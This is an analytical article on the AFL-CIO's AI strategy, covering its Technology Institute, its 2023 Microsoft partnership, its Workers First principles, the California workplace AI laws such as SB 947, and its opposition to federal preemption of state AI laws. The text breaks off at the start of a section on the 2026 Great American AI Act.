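# The AFL-CIO's AI strategy and its position on state AI regulation

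## The AFL-CIO, its Technology Institute and the 2023 agreement with Microsoft

The American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO) is the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. In June 2026 its 65 member unions represented 15 million workers (Brady, 2026, *Can unions power the AI economy?*), including teachers, nurses, electricians, actors and video game testers. The federation lobbies Congress and speaks for organized labor in national politics. It has been developing a policy on artificial intelligence since 2021, when it founded a technology think tank. It entered a partnership with Microsoft in 2023 and published eight principles on AI in October 2025. It has also campaigned against proposals in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Most of this work concerns jobs and working conditions. It is less clear whether the federation also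 considers the dangers of the most capable AI systems a labor issue.

### Who speaks for whom

The AFL-CIO is a federation whose member unions, or affiliates, join voluntarily, bargain their own contracts and take their own positions on legislation. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), for example, have each made deals with technology companies that do not bind other affiliates. Delegates meet in convention every four years. In June 2026 they elected Liz Shuler to a second term as president, the trade site Construction Owners reported in *AFL-CIO Leadership Reelection Signals Continued Focus on Workforce Growth and Training* (2026).

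The AFL-CIO also has a federation in each state, which lobbies that state's legislature and can go further than the national office does. The October 2025 release launching the AFL-CIO's AI principles includes statements from both levels. Shuler rejected what she called a false choice between American competitiveness and workers' rights. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that unregulated AI "poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." Gonzalez co-chairs the AFL-CIO's task force on state AI policy, and the national office was evidently happy to circulate her words. Her statement is not national policy, however, so readers looking for labor's view on catastrophic risk need to check who is speaking.

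Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Normally Congress replaces state rules with a national one, as it did for trucking in 1994 and food labeling in 1990 (*Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, in the newsletter Obsolete). A workplace AI law governs how employers use AI, for instance in hiring, firing, scheduling or surveillance. Colorado's AI consumer protection law, as it stood in mid-2025, required companies to keep hiring data to prove they had not discriminated. Frontier safety means rules and practices to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models, including loss of human control over them. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, would have made developers of powerful models test them for safety and assess their risks. A federal ban on all state AI laws would override both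 kinds of law. So a union that fights such a ban to save workplace laws also protects frontier safety laws, whether or not it has any interest in them.

### The Technology Institute

Shuler created the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the federation's think tank, in 2021 after an internal Commission on the Future of Work and Unions called for a body to help unions cope with technological change. Its stated purpose, according to the AFL-CIO's *Technology Institute* page, is to center working people's "knowledge, expertise, and interests" in the innovation economy. It advises unions on policy and bargaining and works with universities and employers. A 2025 job notice, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute's *Executive Director*, lists an annual Labor Innovation and Technology conference among the director's duties. The institute's first national policy summit on AI drew more than 400 people from unions,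 business and other groups to Washington, according to IFPTE, a union of professional and technical engineers.

Amanda Ballantyne, a labor activist who had run a small-business advocacy network, directed the institute in its first years. By October 2025 Ed Wytkind was interim executive director. He had been president of the AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department and, according to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (*Senior Advisor, AFL-CIO and AFL-CIO Technology Institute*), belonged to the staff team that managed the commission's work. In February 2026 the institute named Lauren McFerran as its permanent head (Smith 2026, *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute*). McFerran had chaired the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections and enforces labor law in the private sector.

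Much of the institute's known money comes from the AFL-CIO. Tax filings compiled in the Grantable database's *Afl-cio Technology Institute* show that the federation gave it about $4.2 million between 2022 and 2024, partly as office space, personnel and legal costs. Three affiliates gave small sums: $20,000 from the hospitality union UNITE HERE, $15,000 from SAG-AFTRA and $7,000 from the stagehands' union IATSE. The Ford Foundation is the main outside funder on record. It gave $250,000 in 2022 to launch the work, which Cause IQ's *Program areas at AFL-CIO Working for America Institute* lists under a sister nonprofit. It gave another $500,000 in September 2023 and $250,000 in September 2025. The Siegel Family Endowment also lists the institute as a grantee, for work on using employees' expertise to improve workplace AI, but does not give the amount. These records track grants from foundations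 and other nonprofits and may omit company payments, so they don't show whether any technology firm has given the institute money.

The institute has its own board, and its publications are not resolutions of the federation's delegates. But the federation provides its offices and part of its staff, so the institute is unlikely to take positions that differ much from the federation's.

### From a merger to a partnership

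The AFL-CIO's agreement with Microsoft grew out of an earlier deal between the company and CWA, an AFL-CIO affiliate. In 2022 Microsoft wanted regulators to approve its $68.7 billion purchase of the video game company Activision Blizzard, and CWA had raised concerns about the merger. On June 13 of that year, Microsoft and CWA announced a neutrality agreement, in which an employer promises not to oppose its workers' efforts to form a union. Microsoft (2022) listed five provisions in the joint release. The company would stay neutral if employees showed interest in joining. Employees could talk freely about the union with one another and with its representatives, use a streamlined process supported by technology to choose whether to join, and keep their choice confidential. Unresolved disputes would go to expedited arbitration. In the same release, CWA dropped its objections and backed the merger.

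Microsoft soon applied the terms at ZeniMax Media, a game company it already owned. About 300 workers there formed a union in early 2023 by signing cards or registering their preference anonymously online, without a government-run election.

On December 11, 2023, Shuler and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the wider partnership at the federation's headquarters in Washington. The joint release from Microsoft (2023) lists three goals. Microsoft would share information about AI with labor leaders and workers, starting with learning sessions in early 2024 and continuing with workshops for particular occupations through 2026. Workers would give feedback directly to Microsoft's AI developers at labor summits hosted by the company. The two organizations would also work together on public policy, especially on skills. They would seek more registered apprenticeships and more federal money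 for career and technical education, and Microsoft and the Technology Institute would write training content together. The release also cites AFL-CIO polling in which 70% of workers worried that AI would replace them, and Microsoft polling in which 70% said they would hand as much work as possible to AI to lighten their load.

The release also announced a neutrality framework for all AFL-CIO affiliates. The HR Policy Association's *Microsoft-AFL-CIO AI Partnership Includes Pathbreaking Union Neutrality Pledge*, written from the employers' side, describes it as a direct pledge covering any of the company's American workers, and perhaps the broadest by a major American company. The New York Times' *Microsoft Agrees to Remain Neutral in Union Campaigns* puts the number of eligible workers at roughly 100,000 but is more exact about the framework, which is officially a template from which any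 group of Microsoft workers can negotiate its own neutrality agreement on terms similar to CWA's. Microsoft workers who wanted a union in 2024 therefore had a written commitment to cite but still needed an affiliate to turn it into an agreement for their group.

The AI goals are less binding than the neutrality terms. The release doesn't provide for arbitration over them, set a number of workers to train, require Microsoft to change a product when workers object to it, or limit layoffs. At the same time, CWA was securing AI terms for its members at ZeniMax, who were negotiating their first contract. According to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Agrees to Union Contract Terms Governing Its Use of AI* (2023), the AI language in that contract set no detailed parameters either. But it was part of a collective bargaining agreement, and such agreements generally let a union file a grievance and take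 it to mediation or arbitration. CWA's president, Claude Cummings Jr., could say that Microsoft was "bound to follow through." Shuler could say something similar about neutrality, which she stressed the company had put in writing, but she had only Microsoft's stated intentions on workers' influence over AI development.

Both sides still benefited. For the unions, neutrality removed the usual obstacle, an employer's campaign against them, at one of the world's most valuable companies, and Cummings predicted that young workers would leave other technology firms for Microsoft because of it. Microsoft got early warning of workers' complaints and, as the HR Policy Association pointed out, perhaps a smoother path for its AI business. The agreement also made the company look better than its rivals, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, called the announcement part of a public campaign to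 set Microsoft apart from them.

### What came of it

The best-documented result is a two-day AI Labor Summit at Microsoft's headquarters in 2024, where union leaders representing teachers, nurses, electricians, public employees, communications workers and entertainment professionals met Microsoft executives behind closed doors. When GeekWire asked how labor's feedback would influence products, Smith gave one early example, which was work with the AFT to automate routine tasks for teachers, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint slides. This feature is useful, but a software company might well have built it without a labor partnership. Shuler said that no disagreements had come up so far and that the two sides were just getting started.

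GeekWire noted that unions had not yet taken hold among Microsoft's core engineering or corporate staff in the United States, and that the industry's organizing momentum was in video games, in areas such as testing and quality assurance. CWA had its own agreement in video games before the AFL-CIO had one with Microsoft.

Little has been published about the partnership since the summit. In June 2026 Shuler told Brady that the partners now work together on training and on policies for responsible AI, and said she wished more chief executives would take the same "leap of faith." Brady's account of the interview includes no count of workers trained and no example of a product that Microsoft changed or withheld at labor's request. Many people may have been trained without anyone publishing a figure. But nearly three years after the announcement, outsiders still cannot tell whether workers' feedback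 has changed anything important in Microsoft's AI.

### Opposite sides of a bill

There is better evidence on the third goal, joint work on policy, but it suggests that the partners were at odds over state AI laws. In June 2025 the Senate was considering a ten-year federal moratorium on such laws, which House Republicans had put into a tax and budget bill. On June 30 the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to senators urging them to remove it. Five days earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) had quoted Fred Humphries, Microsoft's vice president for US government affairs, warning against a future of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security."

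How hard Microsoft itself pushed for the ban is uncertain. The Financial Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were pressing for it. A trade group's role is better documented. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, which summarizes the same report, names Chip Pickering, head of the association INCOMPAS, as having lobbied for the proposal on behalf of members including Microsoft. Humphries's remark is also on the record, but it is an argument against a patchwork of state laws and does not endorse a ten-year ban.

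Some evidence points the other way. Obsolete found that Microsoft had not mentioned preemption in its submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, while OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked for it. It also found that Microsoft never formally opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 frontier safety bill. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized the idea of banning state rules. The first version of The Guardian's *Trump’s plan to ban US states from AI regulation* contrasted his comments with the reports of Microsoft's lobbying. Within three days, the paper had softened the headline and removed the mention of lobbying from the subheading. The edit alone does not show that the reports were wrong. Microsoft most likely supported preemption less eagerly than Meta did and was content to let its trade associations ask for it.

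Its associations have since asked for something narrower. In January 2026 the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, proposed that federal law should displace state law only on issues where Congress has set a national approach. States could not go further than Congress on those issues, but would keep their powers on all others.

None of this broke the 2023 agreement. The joint policy work the partners described covered skills, apprenticeships and support for workers, the areas of AI policy where a union and a software company are least likely to disagree. Neither partner promised to consult the other about who should regulate AI.

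### Approval or influence

Critics questioned Microsoft's motives before the federation was involved. The New Republic argued in 2022 that the company's deal with CWA was plainly meant to ease the Activision merger past the Federal Trade Commission. It recalled that 38 temporary quality assurance workers had formed a union at Microsoft in 2014, and that the company eliminated all their jobs two years later. The timing supports the charge, since CWA endorsed the merger in the same document that set out the neutrality terms. By December 2023 the merger had closed and that motive was gone, but Microsoft still stood to gain from a good reputation on labor. At the 2024 summit, Shuler gave it valuable publicity by calling Amazon "the poster child for what not to do" while she was, in effect, Microsoft's guest.

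The case for such deals is that labor has to get involved early, while products and contract language are still taking shape. Rebecca Givan, who studies labor relations at Rutgers University, argued in SHRM's roundup of the news that employers elsewhere would be more likely to adopt any AI guidelines the two organizations reached because both are so large. Her argument depends on there being guidelines to copy, and the clearest candidate so far is the ZeniMax language, which an affiliate won by bargaining. Because the ZeniMax workers organized under a neutrality agreement, that example supports such agreements much more than it supports summits and feedback sessions. The partnership has not kept the federation quiet, as some feared it would. The AFL-CIO opposed the moratorium without hesitation, and in 2026 Shuler was still complaining to Brady that the country was catering to "the tech bros."

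The joint release does not address frontier safety. Shuler's reference to "trustworthy AI practices" comes closest. The subject was already getting public attention. The week before, Microsoft's shareholders had voted down a proposal to slow the company's AI development. OpenAI's board had also recently fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had played a part in his return. Smith told The New York Times that the episode had not changed the labor initiative, which had been in the works for months, though it raised questions about how AI is governed and perhaps gave "even more credence" to a partnership of this kind. The three goals do not include those questions. In July 2026, after officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of another, Smith discussed the government's handling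 of frontier models with Fortune (2026) and complained that businesses cannot plan without rules.

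## The Workers First principles and the push for state workplace laws

The Microsoft agreement concerned one company, but on October 15, 2025, the AFL-CIO set out eight principles describing what it wants from employers, AI developers and governments in general. They appear in a short document, *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025). According to the federation's launch release, workers and unions from private industry and public services contributed to the principles, and a national education and mobilization program would promote them.

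### What the federation asks for, and from whom

Most of the demands in the AFL-CIO's Workers First principles fall on employers. The federation wants management to negotiate with labor before adopting new technology and to give notice before AI eliminates jobs or parts of jobs. It also wants displaced workers to get income support, retraining and help finding new work, but does not specify who would pay. Employers would have to tell workers what data they collect and how they use it, and workers would have to opt in. A human would review automated decisions, and workers could appeal those on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing without fear of retaliation. Workers could also use their professional judgment to override an AI system, especially where safety or lives are at stake. Those who report harms and misuses of AI would have whistleblower protection.

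The federation makes fewer demands of AI developers. They would have to get creative workers' explicit consent, and pay them, before training models on their work. The federation also wants AI tested before and during use, but does not specify whether the developer or the employer should do it. Both would be liable if their AI harms people, and would face "significant financial penalties" meant to encourage safer systems and compensate victims. In one sentence, the federation calls for holding AI systems themselves liable, but this must be loose drafting, since software cannot pay a fine.

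Under the principles, an agency that funds AI research would have to include workers and unions in it. An agency that buys AI would have to reject unsafe products and negotiate with its employees' unions early, before new tools affect their work. Lawmakers would ban algorithms that discriminate by race, gender, age or disability. For training, the federation favors registered apprenticeships and programs that unions run jointly with management. It has an institutional interest in training because, by its own account, only the Defense Department trains more people than the labor movement.

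### One worker, one warning

Suppose a warehouse installs software to track how many items each worker scans per hour. One worker falls behind for a few days, partly because of bathroom breaks, and the software issues a written warning. Nearly all the demands on employers would apply, but how the worker could enforce them depends on whether the warehouse is unionized.

Unionized workers can pursue most of the Workers First principles through collective bargaining. Unions have already won contract terms that limit surveillance and protect against displacement, according to *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a policy brief from the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-oriented think tank. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveys union members about their experience with such terms. Most American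 workers, however, have no union contract and need a statute. The closest law to what they need is California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, and which takes effect on July 1, 2027.

| Demand | Union contract | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining before the software arrives | Yes, where the union has secured it | No |
| Opt-in consent to tracking | If negotiated | No |
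| Human review of the warning | If negotiated | Yes, if the employer relied mainly on the software |
| Explanation | If negotiated | A written notice and, on request, a description of the worker's data |
| Appeal | Usually a grievance, then arbitration | A person to contact for more information |
| Protection from retaliation | If negotiated | Yes |
| Penalty | Depends on the contract | $500 per violation, with reinstatement possible after a firing |

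CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, explains how the review would work. The software could not be the sole basis for the warning. If the employer relied primarily on it, a human reviewer would have to corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. If the reviewer found the result inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer could not use it. The worker would receive the warning with a notice explaining all this.

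The law's effect will depend heavily on how "primarily" is interpreted. An employer could claim that a supervisor made the decision and the software only advised, in which case the duties to corroborate and notify would not apply. The worker could not sue over this personally, because only the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026).

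The law exempts workers whose collective bargaining agreement expressly waives it, provided that the agreement meets set standards on pay and conditions and contains its own protections against AI oversight. A warehouse union could therefore waive the law in exchange for terms it prefers.

Two other demands fit the example less well. Testing would have to happen before the first shift under the new system, whereas SB 947 is about decisions already made. The right to override AI might help if the software set a dangerous pace, but the federation ties that right to "professional judgment" and was probably thinking more of nurses than warehouse workers.

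### What "safety" means

The principles mostly use "safety" in the sense unions always have. The federation worries about employers who push people to work faster in unsafe ways, and about the resulting stress and injuries. In its publicity, the federation uses the word for almost any regulation of AI. For example, the launch release cites AI bills in all 50 states as evidence that states are prioritizing "AI safety measures."

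The federation also uses "existential" in a workplace sense. In early 2026, Shuler and several state leaders held a press conference in Sacramento on what the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* calls the "existential risks that AI poses to workers." The risks it lists are lost or worse jobs, threats to safety and privacy at work, and violations of civil and labor rights. In writing on frontier safety, existential risk usually means human extinction or something close to it, so anyone who searches the federation's publications for terms like this could easily misread them.

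Some passages reach beyond the workplace. The federation wants testing to protect the public as well as workers, and liability for harm to either. It opposes government AI that degrades public services. In the last principle, which goes furthest, the federation warns that misinformation and deepfakes undermine elections and calls for "serious consequences" for people who use technology against democracy and civil rights.

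None of the eight principles addresses catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to make a biological weapon, or loss of control over AI systems. The principles contain nothing like Gonzalez's remark in the launch release about a threat to humanity. The introduction refers instead to "well-documented negative consequences," meaning harms that people already suffer.

Two of the demands are still broad enough to matter for frontier safety. Whistleblower protection for anyone who reports "harms and misuses of AI" would, on a plain reading, cover an engineer at an AI company who reports that a new model is too dangerous to release. Frontier safety advocates also want developers to meet the second demand, testing before and during use. The federation probably did not write either demand with frontier models in mind, but a supporter of a frontier safety bill could quote both without distorting them.

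### What the 2026 convention added

The principles became part of convention policy in June 2026, when delegates passed the AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7*, a long resolution on good jobs that covers industrial policy, AI and energy. Its AI section repeats the principles' eight headings almost unchanged and adds a campaign with three objectives.

The first objective, guardrails, includes the clearest commitment in the resolution: "We need worker-centered legislation in every state." The delegates wanted these laws to cover harms on and off the job, including discrimination, invasions of privacy and threats to data security. Governments would also have to stop using AI to make decisions about people's rights or as an excuse to eliminate public jobs. The second objective, guarantees, is about job loss. Government, employers and technology companies would share responsibility for a stronger safety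 net, and the delegates endorsed the federal NO FAKES Act for its protections against deepfakes. Under the third objective, growth, public and private employers would bargain over AI, and workers would share in the economic gains.

The language is also angrier than in 2025. The delegates accused "Big Tech billionaires" of recklessly releasing untested and potentially dangerous technologies, and called unregulated AI a "clear and present danger" to safety, privacy and democracy. They also raised a consumer issue, AI systems that use people's data to charge them more because of their zip code.

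In the 2025 principles, the federation wrote that ordinary Americans could shape "how, when and if" new technology is deployed. The most interesting change in the 2026 resolution is that working people would decide "how and whether" AI is developed as well as deployed. Taken literally, this would give workers a say over whether companies build certain AI systems at all, which is a central question in frontier safety. But the delegates gave them no way to exercise it. The closest they came was a demand for workers "at the table" throughout the innovation process, with the stated aim of making jobs safer and better. The resolution also does not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so the new wording is best read as a general assertion of workers' power.

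### The state campaign

The state program is older than the principles. In July 2025, after the Senate had dropped the proposed federal moratorium, the AFL-CIO launched its state AI task force, co-chaired by Gonzalez and Chrissy Lynch of Massachusetts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*, the task force would help unions handle AI in their contracts and draft model bills for other states, based on legislation in places including California and Massachusetts. Gonzalez said that AI must not become "our next NAFTA," referring to the 1994 free-trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which unions blame for the loss of manufacturing jobs.

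Rob Atkinson heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a group close to the technology industry. He told The Washington Post, in a story the Inquirer carried, that limiting AI-driven productivity would slow wage and economic growth. He thought unions should ask Congress for better programs for displaced workers. When the principles came out, Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* cited Yale Budget Lab researchers who had found no clear disruption of the labor market in the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release. These are reasonable points against restrictions meant to save jobs, but they have much less force against rules on surveillance and discipline, which would be worth having even if AI never eliminated a job.

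Shuler and Gonzalez used the Sacramento press conference to put pressure on politicians. Appearing with the heads of the state federations in Iowa, Nevada, Georgia and North Carolina, they told candidates that anyone who wanted working people's support would have to back AI guardrails. Newsom was an obvious target because he had vetoed SB 7, the predecessor of SB 947, the year before.

The federation then published polling to support its case. In May 2026, it reported that workers favored limits on workplace AI by wide margins and trusted unions more than either party to push for policies that protect them (Ryan, 2026, *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says*). The finding about trust calls for some caution because it comes from a union federation. The figures in The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* are similarly one-sided, with 85% agreeing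 that workers must know if AI is monitoring them and 79% insisting on meaningful human oversight. But such statements are easy to agree with, and the figures do not measure how much people would give up for such rules.

### What California enacted

SB 947 passed the California Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, and Newsom signed it on the last day allowed, along with several other union-sponsored bills. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems for discipline and firing. The law also bans employers from using such a system to predict that a worker will exercise legal rights and then punishing the worker for it. This partly addresses the federation's fear of AI as a union-busting tool.

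The other laws are narrower. SB 951 adds information about AI to the notices that employers must already give before mass layoffs, relocations and closures. It applies when AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). AB 1883 bans workplace AI that infers emotions or collects neural data, except for tools that ensure safety. AB 1331 restricts surveillance in workplace bathrooms. AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association sponsored, keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals. Earlier in September, Newsom signed bills to keep AI from replacing California State University faculty and to require that public school employees be human, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

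The unions gave up a lot in SB 947. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages. Legislators also replaced workers' right to a copy of 12 months of their own data with a right to a description of it. They dropped "deactivation," the usual term for cutting a gig worker off from an app, and changed "worker" to "employee." McNerney had already made a concession when he introduced the bill. It required notice only after an employer had used AI in a decision, because Newsom had found the broader notice rules in SB 7 too burdensome, according to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026).

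SB 951 shrank even more. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the original bill would have required employers to give 90 days' notice whenever AI eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. The bill now only supplements the existing layoff law, which requires 60 days' notice and applies only to layoffs of 50 or more workers at employers with at least 75.

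Newsom also vetoed two measures that match demands in the principles (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). One would have given public employees' unions 45 days' notice before an agency bought or introduced AI that affects their members. The other would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. That description fits AB 2575, which would have let clinicians decide for themselves whether to override an AI recommendation.

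Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that the package was a "breakthrough moment" because employers had faced practically no rules on electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the opposition to SB 947, complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards," according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Bernhardt's view is more convincing, given how few rules existed before. But the chamber is right that some standards are vague, and the word "primarily" may cause as much trouble for unions as for employers.

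### Do the principles commit anyone?

The AFL-CIO did not rank its eight Workers First principles, attach bill text to them, or set any deadlines or amounts. Affiliates are free to ignore them, and a legislator could endorse all eight and still vote against SB 947.

The federation answers that the principles are a guide for people who write bills and contracts. At the launch, Lynch called them "a clear road map" for lawmakers and employers. The task force was to supply the bill text, and demands on candidates, like those in Sacramento, were to supply the pressure. California partly supports this account, since bills there became law. But the state federation was already backing a bill on human review of automated firings in the summer of 2025, before the principles existed. The national office seems to have compiled what its state bodies were already seeking more than it directed them.

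The lack of priorities is harder to defend. Bills usually lose provisions before reaching the governor, and the principles don't help a union decide whether to hold out for advance notice, opt-in consent or strong penalties. Progress in other states has also been slow. The Minnesota House's committee papers include a copy of the principles, so the federation's allies are evidently using them elsewhere. But when Newsom signed the bills, 14 months after the task force began, Lynch called California the first state to pass meaningful legislation on AI at work and said it was time for Massachusetts to act.

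The Technology Institute has begun giving Congress some of the missing detail. In spring 2026 it led a letter with the Economic Policy Institute, Workshop, and We Build Progress asking for federal protections that states could exceed (Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026)). The four groups are now publishing a series of policy briefs. The first, the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, came out on October 21, 2026 and recommends larger and longer unemployment benefits with wider eligibility, which is close to what Atkinson had told unions to ask for. The brief raises concerns about a separate program for people who lose their jobs to AI, partly because deciding who qualifies would be hard. SB 951 has a similar weakness, since someone has to establish that AI caused the layoff.

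The second brief, from November 30, urges Congress to strengthen collective bargaining through bills like the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union. The labor movement had made the PRO Act a priority years before ChatGPT was released.

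## The campaign against federal bans on state AI laws

State laws like SB 947 only help workers if Congress leaves them in force. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to their budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate rejected the moratorium, but supporters of preemption have since tried to block state laws through the annual defense bill, an executive order and a bipartisan draft law on frontier AI. The AFL-CIO has opposed each attempt.

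### The ten-year moratorium

The House text would have stopped states and localities from enforcing laws on AI or "automated decision systems," a term broad enough to include software that ranks job applicants. The Economic Policy Institute's *How banning state regulation of AI harms workers* (2025) objected to the breadth of this definition. One exception mainly spared laws that made AI easier to deploy or treated it like any other technology. The other, which House Republicans added after the first committee session on the text, spared laws with criminal penalties.

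Jody Calemine, the federation's director of government affairs, made labor's case that month in the AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*. Much of the letter lists harms by occupation. Secret algorithms assign patients to nurses and put speed ahead of care. Generative AI copies performers' likenesses and writers' work. Warehouse companies monitor workers in bathrooms, and the government has tried to replace experienced federal employees with "shoddy AI systems." Automation could remove the human in charge from vehicles that carry the public, and Calemine thought the ban was broad enough to override state safety rules for automated transit. The list was also useful for building a coalition, since it covered members of most large affiliates.

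Calemine also pointed out that Congress had passed no meaningful AI regulation, while about 40 states had passed AI legislation of some kind. A ban would therefore have removed state rules without replacing them. Fortune (2025) reported that Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, had made the same complaint more bluntly, saying that Congress was unable to regulate AI but could stop states from doing it.

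Calemine was especially scornful of the exception for criminal laws. A state that wanted to stop an unfair scheduling algorithm, for example, would have had to make it a crime. Workers would have had no rights of their own to enforce and would have depended on prosecutors to act. Calemine called this a sledgehammer and said it was no way for industry to innovate either. The objection is a good one, because most workplace laws rely on fines, back pay or lawsuits, and few legislators would want to jail a manager for failing to provide a notice.

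Calemine also made an argument in the letter that was not specific to any occupation, writing that it was hard to predict what AI systems would be capable of, or what new harms they would cause, "next year, let alone over the next ten years." A ban passed in 2025 would have lasted until 2035, whatever developers built in the meantime. Advocates of frontier safety reason in the same way, although the federation's examples were all harms that workers already knew.

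On June 18 the AFL-CIO (2025) sent senators a revised version signed by 32 other labor organizations, including the Mineworkers, the Auto Workers, the NFL players' union and three of the federation's own departments. The signers added concerns about harm to "the broader public" and the use of AI to replace nurses' clinical judgment. The Electrical Workers, the Iron Workers and the Boilermakers also signed, although their members stand to gain from building AI data centers.

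### A compromise that labor liked less

By the end of June, the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had negotiated a five-year version of the ban, meant to allow state laws on matters such as child safety and performers' likenesses. On June 30, Calemine told senators in *Letter Supporting Amendment That Would Strike State-Level AI Regulation Ban* that this version was "dangerously worse" than the original in one respect, and urged them to vote for an amendment from the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey to remove the ban.

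Calemine was concerned about common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case on wrongs such as negligence, fraud and invasion of privacy. The compromise would have stopped states from enforcing even common law against AI abuses where doing so would place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on technology companies. If a hospital's AI system overlooked a patient's symptoms and the patient sued the developer for negligence, the developer could have argued that liability was too heavy a burden on its system, and the court would have had to settle that question before considering the injury. The federation thought that halving the length of the ban did not make up for this.

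Blackburn soon gave up on the deal as well. She said it could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives," and that Congress should pass online safety and privacy laws before blocking the states (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2025). On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The 99 to 1 vote is poor evidence of labor's influence, or anyone else's, because many senators were probably joining a side that had already won. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* credits state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, but not unions. Dozens of attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress on May 16. Calemine's June 30 letter relied on the opposition of Republican and Democratic governors, legislators and attorneys general, presumably because Republican senators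 would listen to them sooner than to the AFL-CIO.

Labor's best claim to some of the credit is the word "creators" in Blackburn's statement. Unions representing actors, musicians and writers had signed the June 18 letter, and Blackburn represents Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act protects artists against unauthorized AI replicas. But the music business wanted that protection too, and her first concern was children. The federation opposed the ban early, brought in unions from very different industries and gave senators a legal reason to reject the compromise, but there is no public evidence that it changed a vote.

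### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in the fall through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. In a November 20 letter, this time signed by Shuler herself, the AFL-CIO (2025) told House members that it was outrageous for technology companies to reopen the question months after such a lopsided vote. Shuler cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. As an alternative to preemption, she asked lawmakers to start from the principles that the federation had published in October.

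Other unions said in a separate letter, published by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), that port automation had already eliminated hundreds of longshore jobs. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption language in the defense bill. The text that Congress released on December 7 did not include preemption. Outside a budget bill, preemption would generally have needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic support.

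President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband money. The administration later proposed a national framework under which Congress would preempt state AI laws.

The AFL-CIO answered the order in the spring 2026 coalition letter that its Technology Institute helped lead. In the text published by the Economic Policy Institute, the signers accused Trump of infringing on states' rights while "offering no federal alternative." Because many states had done nothing, they wanted federal protections for workers everywhere, but as "a floor, not a ceiling," meaning minimum protections that states could exceed. Their reasoning was much like Calemine's point about the next ten years, that a fixed federal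 standard would soon be out of date and states would be unable to respond to new tools.

The letter brought the federation together with groups that work on the risks of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI signed at the start, and the Future of Life Institute joined later. The signers addressed part of their appeal to a new House Democratic commission on AI, which suggests they expected little from the Republican majority. In April 2026, Shuler said that legislation had great potential "but no one has the will," according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. Until that changes, asking for a floor means in practice defending whatever the states enact.

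### An offer that spared workplace laws

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It was much harder for labor to refuse than the moratorium because it included serious federal rules for frontier AI and left most of labor's agenda alone. Earlier bans would have removed state laws without replacing them.

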